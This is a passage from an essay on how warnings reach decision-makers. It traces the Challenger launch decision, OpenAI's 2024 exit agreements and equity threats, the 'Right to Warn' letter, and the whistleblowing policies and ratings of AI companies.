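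Nobody at Thiokol bypassed management to warn of the danger before the launch, though a telephone call to Aldrich might well have stopped it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the limit. Such testimony is easy to give after an accident, so Hardy's statement during the teleconference that he would not overrule Thiokol is better evidence that an objection would have counted if the right people had known of it.

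### What the numbers could have shown

Seven earlier flights had come back with damage in the field joints, after launching at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Managers looked at a list like this on the night of the teleconference and saw no clear pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. Among the flights whose boosters NASA recovered, all 16 undamaged ones had launched at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times, although choosing to test the four coldest after seeing the data makes this evidence look stronger than it is.

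Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published a fuller calculation in 1989. They fitted the curve log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βt* to the 23 flights, where *p* is the chance of damage and *t* is the temperature. The fitted *β* is negative, so the chance of damage rises as the temperature falls. They also estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. At 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at which Challenger launched, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to around 2%. The 13% figure is a long extrapolation, because no earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F (12°C).

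Even so, if the 13% estimate was right, Challenger would have survived about seven times in eight, and many people at Thiokol would have remembered the engineers as alarmists. Five flights had already landed safely since Boisjoly's July memo. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA was planning 24 flights a year by 1990. At a 2% risk per flight, that means a 38% chance of losing at least one shuttle in a year. Waiting for a warm afternoon would probably have saved this crew but left later ones at serious risk. The July memo asked for a way to fix the joint itself, so it was arguably the more important warning.

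### Why they launched

The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also described "relentless pressure" to fly more often, a passage repeated in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. Boisjoly went further and blamed individuals, and by 2003 he believed that some NASA officials should face manslaughter charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012). *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, observes that the Commission's emphasis on poor communication and management there has dominated later discussion. Boisjoly and Lund described the pressure on Thiokol, but Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Deliberate wrongdoing is harder to show, because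 Mulloy seems to have believed that the joint would hold.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people mostly followed the rules. In her account, when the joint did not perform as expected, engineers and managers analysed the damage by accepted methods, judged it tolerable and used that judgment as the baseline for the next problem. She called this the normalization of deviance. Thiokol's engineers took part too, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers rejected the engineers' case the night before the launch because it fell short of the quantitative standard they applied to everyone. But NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the level above, and Marshall did not report this one.

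Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on displaying data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but that their charts presented the evidence badly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* cites his view that showing the results of all the flights could have led to a different decision. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had confused air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, misunderstood the engineers' argument and criticised them for not plotting data they didn't have that night. Boisjoly had told NASA on the call that he had been trying to get more data on cold O-rings since October.

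If Tufte was right, a better graph might have persuaded Mulloy and Hardy, and nobody would have needed another route for the warning. If pressure explains the reversal, a route around the people under pressure would have helped. Vaughan's account is the most discouraging, because employees who have grown used to a danger along with their managers see nothing to warn about. Her account probably explains the years before 1985 better than the last six months before the launch, since Boisjoly called the accepted position on the joint a mistake in his July memo.

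### After the accident

Thiokol's engineers went outside the company only after Challenger was lost. At a closed hearing in February 1986, McDonald heard a NASA official say that Thiokol had some concerns but had approved the launch. He raised his hand and told the commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Boisjoly later read his July memo to the commission.

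Thiokol demoted McDonald. Congressman Edward Markey then introduced a resolution that threatened to bar the company from future NASA contracts, and Thiokol promoted McDonald to vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The new joints worked when flights resumed in 1988, and he stayed at the company until 2001. These later details come from KPBS and don't fit the Los Angeles Times's report that the disclosure destroyed his career.

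Boisjoly fared worse than McDonald. He took medical leave for post-traumatic stress disorder, resigned and became a forensic engineer and lecturer, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*. He said the astronaut Sally Ride, who hugged him after he testified, was the only person who showed him support. He later received several awards for integrity, but said NASA had tried to keep him out of the industry. McDonald's recovery depended on help from a lawmaker with power over his employer's main customer, and few employees can count on such help.

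In 1987 NASA set up the NASA Safety Reporting System for staff and contractors who had raised concerns through normal channels without being heard, or who feared reprisals. They could mail a report to an outside contractor, which removed their names before passing it to NASA's safety office. This let engineers bypass managers like Mulloy, and it might have suited a slow-developing problem like the booster joint in 1985.

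The postal system was much less suited to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, because it could hardly have helped within a 16-day flight. On 16 January 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's left wing shortly after lift-off. Engineers asked for military images of the wing, but mission managers did not pursue them. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling this decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He mentioned the agency's posters telling staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He never sent the email, although it could have reached a senior manager, and later said that engineers were not expected to send messages far above their own level. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, as they had before the Challenger launch.

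### How far the case fits AI companies

Thiokol's 53°F limit resembles a danger threshold for an AI model because the engineers set it at the limit of what they knew. Managers can always call such a threshold arbitrary, and it will look more arbitrary after each release that crosses it without visible harm. Like Lund, a safety team may also have to prove that a release is dangerous when the company should be showing that it is safe. The tester in the earlier example, whose 4 successes in 20 were reported as the model having passed, is in much the same position as Boisjoly.

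But Boisjoly was warning about a single, known hazard, and he could photograph the soot from earlier leaks. Everyone on the call agreed that a leaking joint could destroy the shuttle, but they disagreed about how likely a leak was. AI staff may worry about several dangers at once, some of which nobody has observed, and colleagues may doubt that the harm is possible. A director who hears such a warning will often have less evidence than Aldrich would have had.

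The Challenger decision also concerned a single launch at a set hour, and the outcome was clear within 73 seconds of liftoff. An AI company decides repeatedly whether to train a model, use it internally, release it or give it new tools, and it can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers. A warning that comes too late for one decision may still affect the next. But the company may have no point at which someone has to ask, as Reinartz did, whether anyone disagrees. Harm may also appear months later or have several causes, so an employee who gave a warning may never be vindicated as Boisjoly was.

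NASA's managers were unwilling to launch without the consent of their contractor, Thiokol. The Thiokol engineers' objection was therefore in effect a veto for about two hours, until their own managers withdrew it. AI companies mostly approve their own releases, so an engineer who wanted to stop one would first have to find someone outside the company with the power to block it.

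## OpenAI's departure agreements and the threat to vested equity

People who resign no longer have a job to lose, so they should be freer to warn the outside world. Until May 2024, OpenAI took away much of that freedom through its exit agreements, which asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. It told those who hesitated that they could lose their vested equity. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the agreements in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Within a week, OpenAI had apologised and dropped the terms.

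### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", a stake in the company's future profits, and many employees earned more from these than from their salaries. The units vested over time, so after a set period of work they counted as the employee's own. But holders could not sell them on an open market. They had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that OpenAI arranged at a time it chose.

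When employees joined OpenAI, they signed papers requiring anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days, giving up legal claims against the company. If they didn't, the company would cancel their vested units. Few new employees seem to have given this term much thought. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat of clawback, or taking back pay or equity that an employee has already earned, "egregious and unusual".

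OpenAI's departure agreement included a release of legal claims, which matters little to someone who has no plan to sue, but it also included a lifelong non-disparagement clause that forbade even true criticism of the company. Leavers promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post that quotes these clauses, pointed out that the liability had no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost its author more than they owned. According to the post, another clause banned anything that might hurt OpenAI's business, but Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under the agreement, thought it only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships.

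Read literally, the joining papers required departing employees to sign only the release. An employee could perhaps have kept the units by having a lawyer draft a release without the other promises, but there was little time to find a lawyer. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the joining papers allowed 60 days. One person asked for another week, and a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

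The incorporation papers of the company that held the units went further. They let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested units of any employee it terminated, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who took part in tender offers. One departing employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he would be excluded from future sales. He would have kept units he could not sell, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

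### A leaver's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He refused to sign the departure agreement. TIME puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. By those figures, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

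Suppose another departing employee is in the same position. Signing and staying silent keeps the whole $2.35 million. Signing and later criticising the company risks both the units and a lawsuit. Refusing to sign risks only the $2 million in units, and the employee might reasonably think there was only a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat. The average loss from refusing would then be $200,000, but most people dislike large losses more than an average suggests. If a person values each doubling of wealth equally, as economists often assume, a 10% chance of falling from $2.35 million to $350,000 is as bad as losing about $400,000 for certain, while making the threat costs the company nothing.

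Leavers who risked their vested equity by refusing to sign gained only the option of speaking later. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he was not sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. Leavers had to decide within days whether they would ever want to criticise a company whose most dangerous products might not exist yet. Any eventual warning would also mostly benefit other people, while the leaver bore the cost alone. Unsurprisingly, most people seem to have signed.

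Because Kokotajlo had not signed the agreement, he could say publicly that he had turned it down and expected to lose the money, while people who had signed could not safely admit that it existed.

### Ten days in May 2024

Getahun reported for Business Insider that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, left on Tuesday 14 May. Sutskever wrote a warm farewell message, while Leike wrote only "I resigned." On Friday 17 May, Leike explained that he thought the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture.

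Piper's first report appeared the same day and suggested why so few other former employees had spoken. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a departure agreement. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

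On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated on X that the company had never clawed back vested equity. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He apologised, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and invited worried former employees to contact him.

Piper published her second report, with the company's own documents, on 22 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers, according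 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By the company's account, Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, therefore never lost his units.

### "I did not know"

The documents in the second report made Altman's statement harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that contained the non-disparagement clause. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, which included the powers over vested units, on 10 April 2023. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into those papers without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

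A signature does not prove that a chief executive read every page, since such papers are long and lawyers prepare them. Some former employees drew a harsher conclusion. In 2025, twelve of them asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew. Markov was not a neutral witness, since the filing accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, but he made his claim about Altman to a court under his own name.

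If Altman was telling the truth, information about the provision had failed to reach him for years. Kwon told staff that it dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it only about a month earlier, which would be around the time Kokotajlo left. Yet company representatives had been emailing the threat to departing employees, who had been objecting and hiring lawyers. At least one representative had described it as doing things "by the book". Some people inside the company knew all of this and treated it as routine paperwork.

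The secrecy clause probably made the failure worse. People who signed could not tell former colleagues about the agreement, and current staff did not see the exit papers until they resigned, so nobody was likely to raise the matter at a staff meeting. An executive who did not know that the company was silencing departing employees would also have had little reason to wonder why so few of them complained. Altman would then have learned of the problem from a news report rather than from his own staff.

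If Altman did know about the terms, a better reporting line would not have changed anything, because the executives already understood them and used them until a journalist found out.

### What an unused threat can do

OpenAI's main defence was that it never took anyone's vested equity, and neither of Piper's reports documents a completed clawback. But this is weak evidence that the terms were harmless, because a company has almost nobody to punish if nearly everyone signs and then keeps quiet. Clawing back equity would also have brought lawsuits and publicity, which is a good reason for a company to threaten it without doing it.

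There is less evidence about how much the terms changed people's behaviour. In the discussion below *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one signer who later worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take their equity. They had assumed the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable criticism, and lawyers later told them the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Signing still affected their behaviour somewhat, because they wanted AI companies to trust them to keep their word. Hilton thought some signers might have felt quite constrained and others might never have noticed the clause. Both were willing to discuss the agreement in public, so they were probably not the most frightened signers.

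Outsiders who didn't know about the agreement could also take a former employee's silence for approval. Suppose that 30 of every 100 departing employees have a serious safety concern, and that half of those would voice it if they were free to. Fifteen speak up, and 15 of the 85 who stay silent are worried, or about 18%. If the agreement silences everyone, 30% of the silent group are worried, but an outsider who doesn't know about the agreement would still estimate 18%. The outsider misses 15 warnings and also underestimates how many of the silent employees are worried.

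Some of the former employees who stayed silent had moved into jobs where their opinion of OpenAI mattered. The forum post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and its list included former employees working on AI policy or safety testing, some of them in government. The post raised the concern that such people could not credibly judge a company they had promised not to criticise. Hilton replied that such jobs rarely involve publicly disparaging a company, and that officials often have to give up their equity anyway. He is probably right that most of them could do their work, but a conflict of interest that the holder has promised to keep secret is worse than an ordinary one, because nobody else can take it into account.

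### What the release left in place

Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when the forum post appeared. Piper replied that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone, because many former employees had told her so privately and most people avoid public controversy. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email but could be released if they asked. One person who got the email noticed that they still seemed to be barred from mentioning the agreement, and so from announcing their release. They asked the personnel department for permission and got it.

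OpenAI made an exception for mutual non-disparagement clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the departing employee. Piper thought this covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic. Hilton guessed the exception applied to only a handful of people besides Anthropic's founders. But a few former leaders may know more about how OpenAI makes safety decisions than hundreds of junior staff.

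OpenAI's power over equity sales also remained unresolved. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Piper wanted a firm commitment that nobody would lose the right to sell for criticising the company or refusing to sign a document. The promise not to enforce the old clauses had a weakness for some former employees. The METR researcher, for example, received it in an informal email, but the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

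The confidentiality agreements that employees sign when they join probably matter more for safety warnings than the departure terms do. Kokotajlo accepted no further restrictions when he left, but his confidentiality agreement still bound him. The METR researcher ranked confidentiality as the main deterrent to safety criticism, ahead of the companies' informal power to withhold cooperation or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. A non-disparagement clause also restricts criticism based on public information. Even under OpenAI's new exit terms, the tester who saw a model complete 4 of 20 attacks could not have published the result.

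### The complaint to the SEC

A contract that discourages people from talking to the authorities may be illegal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments, enforces Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, and gives "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" as an example. Because a threat is enough, the defence that OpenAI never took anyone's equity would be weaker under this rule. According to Whistleblower Network News, the SEC's whistleblower rules also apply to privately held companies, which would include OpenAI.

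The SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, was against the engineering contractor KBR. KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The SEC penalised KBR even though the company had agreed to correct the wording and contact people who had signed the old version, so OpenAI's quick changes in May 2024 did not guarantee that it would avoid a penalty. Penalties can also be much larger. J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million in January 2024 over secrecy terms in agreements with its clients.

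The same law firm represented the OpenAI whistleblowers, who complained to the SEC in June 2024 and followed up with a letter to its chairman that became public in July. The letter alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to give up the payments the law offers whistleblowers. It also objected to the secrecy of the agreements. The allegation about consent, if accurate, is the most serious for a feedback channel, because the company would learn of a report before the regulator did and could block it.

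The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, raised the matter with Altman on 1 August, writing that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024). No public penalty against OpenAI appears to have followed, but this does not clear the company, because the SEC can close an inquiry without announcing it. The agency still enforces this kind of rule, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) lists fines over employment agreements that discouraged whistleblowing.

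Even a ruling against OpenAI would have done little for most safety warnings, because Rule 21F-17 protects reports of securities violations. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous would be covered only if the danger also involved something like misleading investors. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out the same gap in whistleblower law generally. The law protected people who reported lawbreaking, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and the other signers of the June 2024 "right to warn" letter were not yet illegal. Lawmakers have since begun to write statutes specifically for AI companies.

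### Exit terms at other companies

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since June and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose those terms.

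His statement followed a claim on the forum that Anthropic had such agreements. A current employee had answered that they had read their contract carefully and found nothing like that. Another reader replied that current OpenAI staff would not have known about their company's clause either.

This kind of severance agreement is milder than OpenAI's terms, because someone who refuses it gives up extra money but keeps everything already earned. But companies often offer severance to people they are dismissing, who may include the employees with the most serious complaints, and paying them to stay silent can suppress a warning as effectively as threatening them.

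TikTok also faced a complaint about its treatment of a former employee's equity. Fortune (2024) reported that a former security manager at the company, now a lawyer, filed the complaint over a non-disparagement clause and shares that TikTok had seized. Two former employees said that TikTok showed shareholders the clause only after they threatened legal action or said they needed it for their records. By contrast, one former OpenAI employee described a time-limited promise not to poach staff or clients from Alphabet, Google's parent company, as "way more normal".

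Companies rarely publish their exit agreements, so outsiders mostly learn about them when a departing employee talks. How much these agreements silence people also depends on how quickly equity vests and when people can sell it. In December 2025 OpenAI ended a vesting restriction for new hires, as Nusca (2025) reported. With faster vesting, employees forfeit less equity by leaving early, but under the old exit terms the company would also have had more vested equity to threaten. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. He had been there for four months, and he said that equity vests only after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, though he still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI.

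Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract clause restricts it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares, which he cannot sell until the company has listed on a stock exchange and a further waiting period has passed. The day after he announced his departure, he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell if they could, according to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026). If he persuades investors, his shares will lose value. Ho's concern was financial, but a safety warning serious enough to delay a major product could also lower the value of a shareholder's stake. Selling would remove the conflict, as it did for the METR researcher, but that person had to wait for one of OpenAI's occasional sales because the company would not let them give the units away.

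## The right to warn letter and the reporting policies that followed

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI dropped its exit terms. They called on companies across the industry to let staff take concerns about risk to the board, regulators, outside experts and, if all that failed, the public. Several companies have since written or published rules for reporting concerns, which meet some of the letter's requests much better than others.

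### The signatories and their argument

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

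The signatories wrote in 2024 that AI companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. They said companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not trust every company to volunteer it, because companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they doubted that unusual corporate structures like OpenAI's would change that.

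Employees could fill the gap, but the signatories saw two obstacles. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. In 2024, the tester in the earlier example, whose model completed 4 of 20 attacks, could have cited only the company's voluntary threshold.

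The signatories limited this argument to the period before governments had effective oversight, and governments have acted since. California now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But the same study found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Outsiders will therefore often struggle to tell whether a company has violated its framework, and an employee who saw the decision being made is still better placed to judge.

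### The four principles

Under the letter's first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk, and it would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would rule out both taking back a critic's vested equity and shutting the critic out of share sales, a power OpenAI had kept.

Under the second principle, a company would help create a process through which current and former employees could anonymously reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories wanted this process to be "verifiably anonymous" so that staff would not have to rely on the company's assurance. The independent organisation would be useful because a director, or even a regulator, may not know whether a result such as 4 attacks in 20 is alarming.

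Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism. Employees could raise concerns about risk with the same three bodies and with the public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. The tester could then write a blog post arguing that the company gave its staff too little time to look for dangerous capabilities, but could not describe the techniques that made the attacks work.

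The fourth principle is the most contentious. Under it, a company would not retaliate against somebody who publishes confidential information about a risk "after other processes have failed". Critics object that colleagues and managers would stop confiding in people who might do this. The signatories had limited the principle by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and the independent organisation once an adequate one existed. Until then, employees would remain free to go straight to the public. At a company with a good process, the tester would have to use it first and could publish the 4 in 20 only if it failed.

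The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If a company carefully considers a concern and rejects it, the company will think its process worked, but the employee may well think it failed. The condition still gives companies a reason to meet the second principle, because the more employees trust the internal process, the less often anyone could invoke the fourth.

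### How OpenAI replied

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company also pointed to its Safety and Security Committee and its existing anonymous hotline, which covered part of the letter's second principle. It made no promise in the statement about public criticism or confidential information.

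The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. In September 2025, however, Anthropic endorsed California's law, which includes such protections.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its internal rules for raising concerns, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). The three-page document let staff report to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the anonymous Integrity Line. It separated misconduct from disagreements over business decisions, including product launches, and sent the disagreements to the teams in charge. An objection to a launch could therefore go back to the people who had planned it. Employees who gave their names when reporting might learn the outcome "on a case-by-case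 basis".

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns. A concern no longer has to involve a broken rule, and the examples include gaps in testing and emerging risks from new capabilities. Employees and contractors can report concerns to the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line. Compliance runs the line and can use it to exchange messages with anonymous reporters. The letter's proposals covered former employees, but the policy mentions them only in an appendix for the European Union.

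Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This review is a good way to detect filtering. If the executive in the earlier example had heard only that the model posed a small remaining risk, Compliance could discover that the 4 in 20 figure had never reached them. But if the executive saw the figure and released the model anyway, Compliance would find nothing wrong by this standard, and the board might never hear of the dispute.

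OpenAI sets much firmer deadlines for handling reports of misconduct than reports of dangerous models. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check in with the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case. For a safety concern, Compliance promises only to tell that person when its review has ended, so a model due to launch in two weeks could easily be released before then.

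Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies that remain private. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. The policy addresses employees and directors and seems to cover outside research partners too.

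Anthropic's approach gives someone reporting a concern a clearer question to argue than OpenAI's does, because a company either followed its framework or didn't. The published policy is also narrower, since the tester would have to show that the release broke the framework, not just that it was unwise. Anthropic described broader rules in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular assessment of AI companies. It said that it also covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy.

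### Companies that keep their rules private

Google DeepMind has no public reporting policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists channels for concerns, promises that nobody will face retaliation and applies to contractors as well as employees. In late 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute, in answers to a survey, that staff could report anonymously to a board member or committee. It also said that it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90, and that staff could go to regulators if it missed those deadlines. As described, these terms were stronger than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but people outside the company cannot read the policy itself.

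Meta shares its whistleblower policy only with the people the policy covers, and in mid-2026 it was still writing a procedure for reporting AI risks. Under the draft, employees could stay anonymous, and their reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A Chief AI Officer will often want a model released, so this route has the same weakness as the ordinary reporting line unless the governance function can act alone.

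xAI said in late 2025 that its private policy explicitly covered violations of laws and regulations, and ticked none of the options for safety concerns that break no law. This is the very limit that the signatories had complained about in whistleblower law. Staff could report to a manager, the legal or personnel departments, or a public authority. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it set no deadlines for a reply.

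Microsoft uses its existing company-wide channels for AI concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does not grade Microsoft but mentions it among large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. A company-wide total is a useful start, but without a separate figure for AI safety, readers can't tell whether any testers have used the system.

### What the ratings measure

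The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts, including Russell, who had endorsed the letter, grades each company in six areas. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. That grade also covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of critics.

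The institute scores the reporting policies separately, from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points. Most of the points come from international standards for whistleblowing systems, and a few concern AI, including one on protection for people who report that a company misled outside evaluators. The points fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group scores. A company gets zero on any point for which the institute finds no information.

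| Company | Who receives a safety concern | Contractors covered | Direct line to the board | Promised reply | Future of Life Institute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably | None published | No deadline published | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Several offices | Yes | Yes, by its own account | 7 days, by its own account | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Compliance team | Yes | None published; Compliance can escalate | When the review ends | 5.4 |
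| Meta | Governance function and two executives (draft) | Probably | None published | No deadline published | 4.7 |
| xAI | Manager, legal or personnel staff | Not stated | None stated | No deadline | 1.0 |

The four leading scores are too close to rank, and at least one of them contains mistakes. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way communication with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's score from 5.4 to 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgment and feedback, which OpenAI promises only for reports of misconduct. A score based only on how OpenAI handles safety concerns would lose the marks for acknowledgment and feedback and be about 4.8.

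Scores also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Google DeepMind earned its 5.6 largely through survey answers about a policy that outsiders cannot see. The institute gave the company 0 for acknowledging reports within a week and 2 for giving feedback within three months, although the company had earlier said it did both. OpenAI told the institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, but this option does not appear in its published policy.

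*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, using only published commitments and supporting each score with quotations. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores cover the whole framework, from identifying risks to governing them, so they can't be used to rank the companies' reporting channels.

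The governance results show how few people a worried employee could turn to. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive whose specific job was managing risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a similar role, and the median company scored zero on this measure. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that combined the best governance practices of its rivals would score 75%, against a median of 20%. The gap was wider here than in any other part of the study, perhaps because companies can copy governance from older industries while methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. Companies could issue a dated receipt for every safety concern without any new scientific research.

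### How the policies compare with the letter

Companies have done more to meet the letter's first principle than the others. OpenAI has dropped its general non-disparagement clause, but it kept mutual non-disparagement agreements and still has confidentiality clauses that it says could affect some forms of public disclosure. Anthropic has told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contain nothing that could deter disclosures about AI safety.

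Meta, by contrast, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her book is not about the safety of AI models, but the case shows current employees that Meta will enforce a non-disparagement clause.

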